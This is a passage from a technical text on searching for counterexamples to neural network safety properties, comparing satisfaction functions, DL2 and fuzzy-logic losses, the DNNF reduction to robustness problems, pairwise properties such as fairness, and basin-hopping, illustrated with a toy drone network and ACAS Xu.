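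Suppose the five scores y1 to y5 are 10, 12, 11, 9 and 14. The satisfaction function is 14 − 10 = 4, and the DL2 loss is 2 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 7. If the search lowers y2 from 12 to 11, the DL2 loss falls to 6, but the satisfaction function stays at 4 because it depends only on y1 and the highest of the other scores.

### The toy rule in both forms

An input breaks the toy drone's rule if y2 ≤ 0.1 and y1 > 1.5. The satisfaction function is the f given above. The DL2 loss of the negated rule is

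L = max(y2 − 0.1, 0) + max(1.5 − y1, 0),

plus ξ when y1 is exactly 1.5. Both objectives use the same two differences. The satisfaction function takes the larger, while DL2 cuts each off at zero and adds them.

Consider the half of the square where x1 < x2. There h1 is zero, so y1 = h2 + 0.1 and y2 = h2. When h2 lies between 0.1 and 1,

L = (h2 − 0.1) + (1.4 − h2) = 1.3

f = max(h2 − 0.1, 1.4 − h2).

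Raising h2 moves the steering closer to 1.5 and the risk further from 0.1 by the same amount, so the two slopes in L cancel and the loss stays at 1.3. The satisfaction function, however, falls from 1.3 at h2 = 0.1 to a local minimum of 0.65 at h2 = 0.75, then rises again.

At (0.6, 0.9), for example, h2 is 0.5, and a search on L cannot move from there. A search on f raises both inputs until h2 reaches 0.75, then also gets stuck. By then f has fallen only from 0.9 to 0.65, and there is no counterexample in that direction.

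DL2 does better than the satisfaction function at (0.9, 0.8). The outputs are y1 = 1.0 and y2 = 0.7, so the differences are 0.6 for the risk and 0.5 for the steering. The satisfaction function uses only the 0.6, and its slopes lead the search to lower both inputs equally. The DL2 loss adds the two differences, which gives slopes of −2 for x1 and 2 for x2. The search therefore raises x1 and lowers x2, moving towards the unsafe corner at (1, 0).

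The gradient of f is zero on 25 per cent of the square, and that of L is zero on about 45 per cent, not counting inputs that already break the rule. A plain gradient search that takes small steps and starts where x1 < x2 fails with either objective. The ReLU behind h1 is off throughout that half, so the gradient gives no information about how to increase h1. No translation of the rule can fix this, because the network itself makes h1 flat there.

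Even a correct objective may not be enough to find counterexamples in real networks. Boetius and colleagues tested the basic iterative method, which repeats the gradient step used in label attacks, on ACAS Xu networks that all had counterexamples to property 2. The method generally failed to find them, even with ten random starting points per search. A global optimiser succeeded with the same kind of objective.

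### Flat spots, mismatched sizes and exact values

Some translations produce a function that is flat even where the network's output changes. Fischer and colleagues compare DL2 with *probabilistic soft logic*, in which values run from 0 for false to 1 for true and "a and b" becomes max(a + b − 1, 0). Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 must both equal 1, and the search starts with both at 0.2. The value is max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0, and it stays at 0 for any small change, so the search has no direction to follow. DL2 gives |0.2 − 1| + |0.2 − 1| = 1.6, which falls as either number rises.

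A loss that adds several terms is hard to minimise when the terms differ greatly in size. Fischer and colleagues describe a search for an altered image that must stay within a distance ε of the original and lower the correct label's score to a threshold. The loss adds the excess distance to the excess score. If distances are in hundredths and scores in tens, a gradient method mainly reduces the score and does little to reduce the distance.

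A maximum is just as sensitive to units. DroNet, the drone network, has to keep its steering angle within 5 degrees of straight ahead when its collision probability p is at most 0.1. The satisfaction function is

f = max(p − 0.1, 5 − |angle|).

The probability term can never exceed 0.9, so it has no effect on the search until the angle is within a degree or so of the limit. Rewriting the rule in radians changes the limit to 0.087. The angle term then can never exceed 0.087, so the search depends only on the probability whenever p is above 0.187, even though both versions of the rule have the same counterexamples. Scaling each term by its typical range would be a sensible precaution, but neither correctness theorem requires it.

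Products magnify differences in scale. For ACAS Xu property 8, an input is a counterexample if at least one of y3, y4 and y5 is no higher than both y1 and y2. DL2 turns the "or" between these three cases into a product of three sums. If y1 to y5 are 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4, the loss is (4 + 3) · (2 + 1) · (3 + 2) = 105, while the satisfaction function is 2. Multiplying every score by ten raises the satisfaction function to 20 and the loss to 105,000.

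A product can also stall a search between two options, at a point where the loss is flat. Fischer and colleagues tested this by having DL2 search for a number i that is either below −c or above c. Between the two limits, the loss is c² − i², which is flat at i = 0 and slopes gently down on both sides. DL2 found a solution in every run, even with c as high as about four million, so the flat spot did little harm in this one-dimensional test.

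Minimum and maximum have a different weakness in that only one term at a time affects the slope. This matters most when a rule limits the largest change to any pixel, because each step of the search then gets a slope from only one pixel, even if hundreds are over the limit. DL2 therefore replaces the limit on the largest change with a separate limit on every pixel, joined by "and". The meaning is the same, but every pixel over the limit contributes to the slope. Fischer and colleagues report much faster searches as a result.

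Exact values cause trouble in both schemes. If a counterexample requires two outputs to be equal, the DL2 loss |a − b| leads the search towards equality, but rounding may keep the loss from reaching exactly zero. For a strict inequality, DL2 adds ξ only when the two sides are equal, so the penalty has no slope to steer the search away from that point. The satisfaction function has no strict comparisons. For an output of y1 = 1.6 and y2 = 0.1, the toy rule is broken, but f is 0, which counts as satisfied. This error occurs only exactly on the boundary, so it rarely matters in a search, but the final check should use the original rule.

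### Keeping the input region out of the objective

A counterexample also has to lie inside the input region, which can contribute far more comparisons than the rule. In one example, Fischer and colleagues look for a colour image that a network labels as a truck and that differs from a given picture of a deer by less than 25 in every pixel value and by more than 5 in at least one. The image has 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 values, and each must lie between 0 and 255, which makes 6,144 comparisons. The label adds nine more, one for each rival class, and the two distance limits add one each.

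If all of these went into one sum, the pixel ranges would dominate the 11 terms that express the question. DL2 takes the 6,144 comparisons out of the loss and passes them as lower and upper bounds on each value to L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based optimiser that accepts such bounds. When DL2 searches for violations during training, it uses projected gradient descent instead. Projection also works for some regions that are not boxes, such as balls and line segments, because the nearest point inside them is easy to compute. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues likewise give the input box to the optimiser and keep only the output rule in the function.

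The figure of 11 counts each distance limit as one term. When DL2 splits the upper limit into one comparison per value, that limit alone becomes 3,072 terms. The upper limit defines a box around the deer image, so a tool could treat it as bounds too.

Another experiment by Fischer and colleagues shows how much adding many conditions can slow the search. They looked for a change to an image of a handwritten nine that would make the network assign it a chosen different label, and required the change to increase from left to right along some of the rows. Each row adds 27 comparisons. Without these conditions, a search took 0.02 seconds on average. With all 28 rows, or 756 comparisons, it took 101 seconds, though the searches still succeeded for all nine target labels. When they also required the same condition for all the columns, only one of the nine searches succeeded within five minutes.

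### Asking a network questions

DL2 has a query language modelled on SQL, the standard language for databases, so users don't have to write the loss themselves. A query for the toy drone would look roughly like this:

```
find x[2]
where x in [0, 1],
      N(x)[1] <= 0.1,
      N(x)[0] > 1.5
```

The "find" line declares an unknown list of two numbers. The "where" lines state the conditions, with commas meaning "and". Indices start at zero, so N(x)[0] is y1 and N(x)[1] is y2. An optional "init" line sets the starting point, and a "return" line makes the query return something other than the input. DL2 turns the range into bounds and the other two conditions into a loss, then runs the optimiser until the loss is zero or time runs out. A query can also refer to several networks or to the value of a single hidden neuron.

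Fischer and colleagues wrote 18 query templates and filled in each one ten times, with different networks, classes and images, for each of five image datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Each query had a two-minute limit. Some templates asked for any image with a given label, others for an image on which two classifiers disagree, and others for an input that makes an image generator produce such an image. Two templates did not apply to ImageNet, which left 880 runs. DL2 completed 835 of them, or 95 per cent, usually within 40 seconds. One template only runs a network on a given image, so the total slightly overstates the search's success.

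Three templates, which require the answer to stay within a set distance of a given image, account for 33 of the 45 failures. On ImageNet, DL2 solved only 2 of the 30 queries with this requirement, compared with 129 of the other 130. Fischer and colleagues conclude that DL2 scales well to large networks, which is true for queries without a distance limit. They also point out that nobody knows whether the unsolved queries have solutions. But an ImageNet image has 150,528 values in these networks, so splitting a distance limit into one comparison per value produces a very large sum, which may well explain the failures.

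This test shows that one language can express many kinds of question, but all its networks process images, so it provides little evidence about rules for controllers such as ACAS Xu.

### Fuzzy and smoothed logics

Researchers call any such translation a *differentiable logic*. Many are borrowed from fuzzy logic, which philosophers and mathematicians developed long before neural networks needed it. The main options are:

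| Translation | True means | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction function | 0 or more | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| DL2 | exactly 0 | a + b | a · b |
| Gödel | 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Product | 1 | a · b | a + b − a · b |

The three fuzzy logics at the bottom use values from 0 to 1. That suits a classifier's probabilities, but an aircraft's scores need converting first, and the conversion can remove the slope. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) assigns 1 to every comparison that holds, and assigns a failed comparison a lower value the further it is from holding. "y1 ≤ 1500" then has the value 1 whether y1 is 100 or 1499, so a search has no slope to follow until it has already found a violation.

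Affeldt and colleagues encoded six of these logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and none had every desirable property. A theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas makes some compromise unavoidable. It says that no way of combining two numbers can have all three of these properties:

- "a and a" has the same value as a
- the grouping of terms makes no difference
- the result improves whenever either term improves.

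Taking the minimum over a rule's conditions is idempotent and associative, but it lacks shadow-lifting, meaning that improving any condition except the worst leaves the value unchanged. A search on the minimum can therefore ignore most of the rule. DL2 uses a sum, which is associative and has shadow-lifting but isn't idempotent, so stating a condition twice doubles its weight.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a compromise called QLL, which replaces the maximum of a and b with

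(1/p) · log(e^(p·a) + e^(p·b)).

This exceeds the true maximum by at most (log 2)/p and approaches it as p grows. Both terms contribute to its slope, with more weight on the larger. In QLL low numbers mean true, so this formula represents "and", and the translation of "y2 ≤ 0.1 and y1 > 1.5" is a smoothed version of the toy function f.

Smoothing helps at (0.9, 0.8), where f led the search to lower both inputs. With p = 5, the risk term gets a weight of 0.62 and the steering term 0.38. The combined slopes are about −0.51 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the search now raises x1 and lowers x2, as it did with DL2. But the sign of the smoothed value is no longer reliable near zero. At (0.85, 0.1) the steering is 1.6 and the risk is 0, which breaks the rule, and f is −0.1, but the smoothed value is about 0.04. A search that accepted only negative values would miss this counterexample, so it has to test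 each candidate against the original rule. Smoothing also doesn't help at starting points where x1 < x2, because h1 is still off there.

Flinkow and colleagues compared seven logics by training small image classifiers with each. They then attacked every network with a form of projected gradient descent and ran a verifier on a random subset of the test images. The results below are for ordinary label robustness on handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.2. They are percentages of images, averaged over five training runs.

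| Logic used in training | Attack found nothing | Verifier proved the property | Undecided after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Product | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| STL | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

STL is a smooth translation from work on signals that change over time. The Gödel row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on attacks, because the attack found nothing for almost 95 per cent of the images, while the verifier found counterexamples for nearly every image it checked. For QLL, the attack and the verifier roughly agree.

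These differences can't all be due to the search objective, because the networks in each row were also trained differently. The results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for QLL's 46 per cent. A simpler property, which requires only that the correct label's score stay above a threshold, gives a cleaner comparison. It contains no "and" or "or", so DL2, STL and QLL differ only in that DL2 cuts the loss off at zero once the property holds. The verifier proved the property for 93.4 per cent of images with STL and with QLL, and for 24.2 per cent with DL2.

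Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the missing slope is part of the reason. Their training procedure looks for bad inputs by maximising the loss of the property, L(φ), and DL2's loss is flat wherever the property holds. Fischer and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the negated property, which has a slope there. The result is therefore a good argument against maximising L(φ), but a weaker one against DL2 as its designers use it. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative and say they cannot adequately explain why QLL does better.

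*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) also finds many of the standard fuzzy operations, including some of the most popular, highly unsuitable for learning by gradients. The Reichenbach implication, which gives "if a, then b" the value 1 − a · (1 − b), is one of those with sensible slopes. The stop-sign rule of Dankworth and Schwalbe takes this form if "and" is a product and "if a, then b" is read as "not (a and not b)". *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) warns that searches with Gödel's minimum and maximum can stall in shallow local minima, like the one at 0.65 in the toy network, and describes a remedy that adds random noise to the values being optimised.

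Almost all of this evidence comes from training, where the logical loss is traded off against the ordinary one. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) reports that the weight between the two is hard to tune and strongly affects the results. A counterexample search on a trained network has no such weight, so the rankings may not carry over. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would change only the translation while keeping the same network and the same general property. However, a tester can run searches with several translations and keep any counterexamples they find, since checking a candidate takes a single run of the network.

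## Rewriting a general property as a robustness problem

A satisfaction function or a DL2 loss is useful only if the attack accepts a custom objective, but most published attacks require a classifier and a label. Shriver and colleagues add layers before and after the network to make a classifier with two labels, "no violation" and "violation". An unmodified label attack can then search for an input with the label "violation", and every such input is a counterexample to the original property. Their tool DNNF (deep neural network falsifier) performs this reduction.

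### Building the classifier

Given a network N and a property, the reduction has five steps:

1. Negate the property. An input that satisfies the negation is a counterexample.
2. Write the negation as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a set of linear inequalities joined by "and". Logicians call this disjunctive normal form and each alternative a disjunct. The remaining steps build a separate classifier for each disjunct.
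3. Put a layer, the prefix, in front of N. It takes numbers z_i between 0 and 1 and stretches them to fill the input box: x_i = l_i + (u_i − l_i) · z_i, where l_i and u_i are the lower and upper bounds of input i.
4. Carry the inputs x past N and join them to its outputs, so that the next layers can use both.
5. Add two final layers, the suffix. The hidden layer has one ReLU per inequality, which outputs the amount by which the inequality fails, or 0 if it holds. The last layer outputs the sum s of these amounts as the score for "no violation" and a constant 0 as the score for "violation".

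Every classifier must then satisfy the same robustness property, that s > 0 for every z in the unit cube. None of the amounts can be negative, so s is 0 exactly when all the inequalities in the disjunct hold.

The prefix also puts all the inputs on the same scale. A step of 0.1 in z moves each input by a tenth of its range. In ACAS Xu, one input is a distance of tens of thousands of feet and another is an angle of a few radians, so without rescaling no single step size would suit both.

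The prefix enforces the limits on single inputs, so the suffix needs the inputs only for conditions that involve several of them, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1, or an input and an output, such as y1 ≤ 1 + x1. For x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the prefix covers the smallest box around the permitted region, and the suffix excludes the part of the box outside that region. In y1 ≤ 1 + x1, the output limit depends on the input, which SpecRepair's fixed output set does not allow.

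### The DroNet rule

Let P be DroNet's collision probability and S its steering angle in degrees. The negation of its rule, that S must lie between −5 and 5 whenever P ≤ 0.1, is

P ≤ 0.1 and (S < −5 or S > 5),

which has two disjuncts, "P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5" and "P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5". The reduction therefore produces two classifiers. Pixel values already run from 0 to 1, so the prefix changes nothing. Leaving aside the strict inequalities for a moment, the sums are

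s_low = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5)

s_high = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S).

Suppose DroNet outputs P = 0.3 and S = 3 for some image. Then s_low is 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 and s_high is 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, so both classifiers output "no violation". An attack needs to succeed on only one of them. An attack on the second classifier searches for an image with a lower s_high, by reducing the collision probability and increasing the angle. If it reaches an image with P = 0.08 and S = 6, s_high is 0 and the image breaks the original rule.

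### The toy rule and the DL2 loss

The toy drone breaks its rule when y2 ≤ 0.1 and y1 > 1.5. That is a single disjunct, so there is one classifier, and its sum is

s = ReLU(y2 − 0.1) + ReLU(1.5 − y1).

Since ReLU(z) is max(z, 0), this is the DL2 loss for the same conjunction, except in how it treats the strict inequality. The reduction raises the threshold to the next number the computer can represent, about 1.50000012 in single precision, instead of adding DL2's penalty ξ.

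The rewritten network therefore has the same flat areas as the DL2 loss, which cover about 45 per cent of the square. The two methods differ more when a rule has several disjuncts, because DL2 multiplies their losses while the reduction attacks each disjunct separately.

From (0.6, 0.3), the label attack on the original toy network moved in the wrong direction. At that point, s is 0.8 and has the same slopes as the satisfaction function, so the same attack on the rewritten network reaches the unsafe corner (1, 0) in one step.

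The attack still uses the cross-entropy, which for these two scores is

J = log(1 + e^(−s)).

Raising J always lowers s, but J becomes very flat when s is large. Its slope is −0.31 at s = 0.8 and about −0.000000002 at s = 20. Single-precision arithmetic can round the second slope to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. A drone steering at −15 degrees makes s_high at least 20. With angles in radians, the same 20-degree gap would add only 0.35, so the choice of units affects this search too.

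The rewritten network also needs a rule for ties, because s cannot fall below 0 and both scores are therefore 0 at every counterexample, including (1, 0). Shriver and colleagues count a tie as a violation, but other conventions are common. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), for example, gives ties to the label with the smallest index. With that convention, the rewritten network would never output "violation", and an attack would miss every counterexample. *Property Reduction*, from the documentation of DNNV, a companion tool for verifiers, describes a variant that avoids ties by checking directly whether s is greater than 0.

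### The equivalence theorem

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original network satisfies its property if and only if every rewritten network satisfies its robustness property. The proof rests on three facts: the prefix reaches every point of the input box, so it misses no candidate counterexamples; the suffix outputs s = 0 exactly when all the inequalities of its disjunct hold; and any violation of the property satisfies at least one disjunct.

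The theorem guarantees that a counterexample to a rewritten problem shows a real violation of the original property, and that if the original property has a counterexample, so does at least one rewritten problem. An attack may still fail to find it. Verifiers can use the equivalence too. *DNNV* (2021) translates properties into robustness for the verifier MIPVerify and into limits on output values for Reluplex, because each tool accepts only that form.

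The theorem assumes that the permitted inputs and outputs form unions of convex polytopes (flat-sided shapes without dents), each described by linear inequalities. The prefix also needs finite lower and upper bounds for every input. Properties that involve absolute values can still meet these assumptions, because absolute values split into linear cases. For instance, Shriver and colleagues wrote rules for digit classifiers under which the scores of two classes must be closer to each other than either is to the score of a third. The negation of such a rule has four disjuncts with two inequalities each.

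Strict inequalities require another assumption, that the network runs in computer arithmetic. The reduction replaces y1 > 1.5 with "y1 is at least the next representable number after 1.5", but the real numbers have no next number after 1.5. The proof therefore does not cover the idealised real-number networks that many verifiers analyse. Roy and colleagues let users state explicitly in a query that a solver may use real numbers, but warn that the answer may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

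When the prefix stretches an input, rounding can also push it slightly outside its box. A reliable tool converts each candidate back to the original inputs and runs the original network on it. Ladner and colleagues report that a late bug in how Shriver's new tool, Agate, processed counterexamples made them invalid, which contributed to its thirteenth and last place in the 2026 competition.

### What does not fit

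A limit on the straight-line distance between two images involves squares, so the region it defines has a curved boundary. An analyst could approximate the region with a polytope, but this would admit false counterexamples if the polytope is too large and exclude real ones if it is too small. Products of variables cause the same difficulty. VNN-LIB, the standard query language, allows them in version 2.0, so it can now express rules that the reduction can't handle.

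The rewriting handles whole-number and categorical inputs only in principle. A single point is a polytope, so a finite set of permitted values is a union of polytopes, but each combination of values may need its own classifier. If the tester instead lets a gradient attack vary these inputs continuously, the attack may return an invalid input, such as a loan applicant with 2.4 children.

The reduction also needs a property that begins "for every input", whereas testing for a backdoor means checking whether there is a small patch such that every image carrying it gets a particular label. Wurm proves that, when the patch's pixel values come from a finite set, no general method can do this with a number of robustness checks polynomial in the problem's size, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. An attack can still look for an image on which one given patch fails, but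 it would have to repeat this search for every possible patch.

### How the number of problems grows

The number of classifiers depends on the form of the rule as well as its meaning. ACAS Xu property 8 requires y1 or y2 to be lower than each of y3, y4 and y5. Written directly, it has two alternatives with three comparisons each:

(y1 < y3 and y1 < y4 and y1 < y5) or (y2 < y3 and y2 < y4 and y2 < y5).

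A counterexample must make y1 and y2 each fail at least one of their comparisons. Expanding this condition gives 3 · 3 = 9 disjuncts. Three would be enough, because if y1 and y2 each fail against some rival, both fail against the lowest rival. The three disjuncts are: y3 ≤ min(y1, y2), y4 ≤ min(y1, y2), and y5 ≤ min(y1, y2).

In general, a rule that permits k labels and excludes r others yields r^k disjuncts when software expands it mechanically, but only r after this simplification. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a rule that an image must get one of ten particular dog breeds would produce about 9 · 10^29 classifiers, one per disjunct, instead of 990. Even an ordinary robustness property for ten digits becomes nine classifiers, one per wrong label, so attacking the original network directly is simpler in that case.

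Agate merges all disjuncts into one model. A network can do this by outputting the smallest of the sums, which ReLUs can compute because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). A gradient search on the merged model follows only the disjunct currently closest to holding, whereas separate classifiers give each disjunct its own search. Merging also doesn't reduce the number of sums, so a mechanical expansion can still make the model too large to build.

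### What the algorithm covers and what DNNF covers

Of the 17 benchmark sets that Shriver and colleagues surveyed, the algorithm supports 16 in full. The exception is a set of two rules about how a cruise-control system behaves over time. The published tool supports 13 sets in full, two in part and two not at all, because it accepts only boxes, or unions of boxes, as input regions. It therefore can't handle a set of ImageNet properties about all the images on a line between two pictures, or 150 of the 200 properties for a self-driving car network. Those 150 allow changes in brightness or contrast, or limit the total change across all pixels.

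These counts overstate coverage of non-robustness properties, because 92 per cent of the surveyed properties were already robustness properties. Of the other 532, the algorithm supports 530 and the tool supports 380 (71 per cent).

Other researchers have since built on DNNF. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a network on data from a physical system, then uses DNNF to run standard label attacks on that network. A counterexample found this way holds for the trained network but may not hold for the physical system.

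### Two networks or two inputs

The reduction also works for properties that compare two networks, or one network's outputs on two inputs, once an engineer has joined the two networks, or two copies of the one network, into a larger network.

| Property | How the two inputs are related | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of two networks | identical | some output differs by more than ε |
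| Individual fairness | identical except for protected attributes, such as race or sex | the labels differ |
| Monotonicity | identical except for one input, which is higher in the second copy | the output is lower in the second copy |
| Global robustness | every input differs by at most ε | an output differs by more than δ |

*Equivalence* is the natural test after compression. If the original and compressed networks each have m outputs, the negated property has 2m disjuncts with one inequality each, because each output of the compressed network may be too much higher or lower than the original's. For classifiers, an engineer may care only about the label. With ten classes, two networks can assign different labels in 90 ways, and each becomes a disjunct with 18 comparisons.

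Shriver and colleagues built a benchmark of 291 equivalence properties for two networks that classify small photographs, one with about 62,000 neurons and the other with more than 588,000. Of the properties, 91 cover every possible image and 200 cover a small region. The verifiers in their study could not run on the network that merges the two. Neither network is a compressed version of the other, so disagreements are to be expected. The benchmark therefore tests the search more than a realistic requirement.

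*Monotonicity* is a legal requirement in some uses. Wurm gives the example of credit scoring, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Suppose someone requires that the toy drone's steering y1 never falls as x2 rises. The combined network has three inputs, x1, x2 and x2', and the sum for the negated rule is

s = ReLU(x2 − x2') + ReLU(y1' − y1),

again with a tiny adjustment for the strict inequality. Start with both copies at (0.6, 0.3). Their outputs are equal, and the slopes tell the search to lower x2 and raise x2'. A step of 0.1 gives (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), where the steering is 0.9 and 0.5. Raising x2 has lowered the steering, so this pair is a counterexample. The condition x2 ≤ x2' is not a box, however, so this version needs the full algorithm and not just the published tool.

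*Global robustness* can produce a very large suffix. For a pair of DroNet images, limiting the difference at each of 40,000 pixels takes 80,000 inequalities. An engineer can avoid them by writing the second image as x + d, where each entry of d lies between −ε and ε. The limit is then a box that the prefix can enforce, and the suffix only has to check that x + d is a valid image. The two images are interchangeable, so it's enough to search for a pair in which the first output is higher.

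Labels have to change somewhere in the input space, so *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts global robustness by requiring two nearby inputs to have the same label only when the network is highly confident about one of them. Requiring outputs to be exactly equal is usually too strict as well. Wurm considers a rule that a secret input must not affect the output, and points out that a trained network will break this rule if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, though typically by a margin too small to matter.

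Wurm also shows that, for ReLU networks, equivalence, monotonicity and fairness are in the same complexity class as a simple limit on the outputs. All of them are hard to prove in the worst case, but a claimed counterexample is easy to check. They still differ in practice, because running two copies doubles the size of the network and can double the number of inputs.

Merging the copies also discards information that a verifier could use. Roy and colleagues point out that a solver given only a single large network can't share bounds between the copies. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as happens after retraining or storing the weights at lower precision. Merging has little effect on a gradient attack, which only runs the network and computes gradients.

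### Dedicated searches for pairs

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a tool that uses paired copies of a network to search for unfair decisions. The copies share all the ordinary attributes but have separate protected attributes, and a final node outputs 1 if their labels differ and 0 otherwise. A gradient attack could not use this output because it is flat almost everywhere. Instead, PyFair runs the network on one input, records whether each ReLU is on or off, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that would switch one of them. It repeats this until the labels differ. The solver can also keep categories and whole numbers valid if someone writes those conditions down.

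Huang and colleagues first tested a simpler search that starts from real records and changes only the protected attribute. With up to 1,500 starting records per model, it found unfair pairs in 23 of 25 small models, compared with 19 for Fairify, an earlier tool. The comparison is not quite even, because Fairify was limited to 30 minutes per model, while the new search took longer than that on two of the five models where only it succeeded. Random sampling had measured a discrimination rate of 0 per cent in four of the models where the search found unfair pairs.

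PyFair's search of the paired network found counterexamples in 15 of 17 models when several protected attributes could change at once. In one of the other two, GC4, it finished without finding any. But Fairify had reported an unfair pair for GC4 that differed only in sex, and PyFair's search allowed both sex and age to change. If both tools used the same input ranges, PyFair missed a counterexample.

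PyFair also found unfair pairs in three models that had been retrained with other researchers' methods to make them fairer. Retraining had cut the measured discrimination rate from 9.33 per cent to between 1.00 and 2.61 per cent, but a single unfair pair breaks the property, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model is fair. When Huang and colleagues removed the protected attribute's influence from five models by setting its weights to zero, PyFair could prove only two of them fair within 30 minutes.

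*MAFT* (2024) searches for discriminatory pairs without access to the network's internals. It estimates the gradient from the network's outputs and uses it to guide the search, which starts from varied examples in the original data.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier for global robustness that also reports counterexamples. SABRE bounds each neuron's values in the two copies of the network and also the difference between them. Suppose two inputs to the toy network differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Bounding each copy separately puts y1 between 0.1 and 3.1 in both, so the two outputs could appear to differ by as much as 3. Applying SABRE's linear bounds to the differences lowers this to 0.5, while the true maximum is 0.4.

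If the limit δ is 0.45, the bound of 0.5 indicates a possible violation. SABRE runs the network on the suspected pair and finds that the outputs differ by no more than 0.4, so the pair does not violate the property. It then splits the problem by whether a neuron's input is higher in the first copy or the second, whereas earlier methods split by whether a neuron is on or off in one copy. In the toy network, a single split on x1 + x2 lowers the bound to 0.4 in both cases, which proves the property.

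Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, covering ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems than methods that split individual neurons, and it was faster. SABRE is incomplete because its bounds on individual neurons remain approximate even after it splits every difference.

A search that supplies training examples doesn't need to find the worst violation. *SMiLE* (2025), a method for training networks to obey rules about pairs of inputs, accepts any pair that breaks the rule. Its search starts with a short time limit, which doubles until the search finds such a pair, proves that none exists or reaches a maximum time. To save time, the search replaces most of the network with approximate bounds, so a pair it finds may break the rule only in the approximation.

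## Searching the whole input region: basin-hopping and other global methods

A robustness attack starts near a labelled input and searches only a small box around it. Property 2 of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, covers a far larger region. The intruder can be in any direction, on any heading, and anywhere from about 55,948 to 60,760 feet away. No input in this region is an obvious place to start. Many of the network's 300 ReLUs can also switch on or off within the region, so the slopes at one point are a poor guide to the slopes elsewhere. This may be why the basic iterative method generally failed to find violations of property 2 from ten random starting points, although a global optimiser succeeded.

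### Two traps in the toy network

The toy drone network breaks its rule when the steering y1 is above 1.5 and the collision risk y2 is at most 0.1. The rule's satisfaction function, f = max(y2 − 0.1, 1.5 − y1), is negative when that happens. A local search on f can fail in two ways.

A search that starts at (0.2, 0.6) cannot move, because both ReLUs are off there and every slope is zero. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.7) stops at (0.775, 0.975), a local minimum where f = 0.65, far from the unsafe corner at (1, 0).

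Random sampling avoids both traps because it does not use slopes. The unsafe patch covers about 3.6 per cent of the square, so uniform sampling takes about 28 draws on average to hit it, and 82 draws give a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit.

The tester could also run a local search from each random point. With small steps, this succeeds from any start where x1 > x2 and fails from the other half of the square, so it takes two starts on average. But each local search runs the network many times, so the total number of runs may be no lower than 28. Local search becomes worthwhile when counterexamples are rarer. If the steering limit were 2.0 instead of 1.5, the unsafe patch would shrink to about 0.19 per cent of the square, and sampling would need more than 500 draws. A local search would still succeed from about half of starting points.

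### Basin-hopping

*Basin-hopping* starts each local search near the result of the previous one, rather than at a random point. A *basin* is the set of starting points from which a local search ends at the same minimum. The method comes from chemistry, where researchers wanted to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a cluster of atoms. Most arrangements relax into a stable one nearby, but that one rarely has the lowest energy. David Wales and Jonathan Doye described the method in its present form in 1997.

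The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run a local search from a starting point. Call the result x and its value f(x).
2. Add a random amount to each input of x, up to a maximum step size.
3. Run a local search from the new point. Call the result x'.
4. If f(x') is no higher than f(x), move to x'. If it is higher, move to x' with probability e^(−(f(x') − f(x))/T), and otherwise stay at x.
5. Return to step 2, keeping a record of the best point so far.

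Step 4 is the *Metropolis rule*, and T is the *temperature*. At a high temperature, the search often accepts a worse minimum, so it can cross a poor region to reach a better one. A falsifier can stop as soon as any point violates the safety property.

A random jump may land outside the input region. The search can then clip the new point to the nearest permitted one or draw another jump. *Constrained curve fitting for semi-parametric models with radial basis function networks* (2024), which uses basin-hopping to fit small networks to data, takes the second approach for parameters that must be positive.

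A local search runs after every jump, so the Metropolis rule compares only the values at the minima. The toy network has only three such values: −0.1 for starting points where x1 > x2, 0.65 for the quarter of the square where x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 > 1, and 1.4 for the quarter where both ReLUs are off.

The table shows a short run with a step size of 0.5, a temperature of 1, and jumps chosen to illustrate the rule.

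| Stage | Local search starts at | Local search ends at | f at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.7) | (0.775, 0.975) | 0.65 | first minimum |
| Hop 1 | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.4 | worse by 0.75, rejected |
| Hop 2 | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.875, 0.125) | −0.1 | counterexample |

The Metropolis rule accepts the first hop with probability e^(−0.75), or 47 per cent. In this run it rejects the hop, so the second jump starts from (0.775, 0.975) again. The second local search ends at an input where the steering is 1.6 and the risk is 0.

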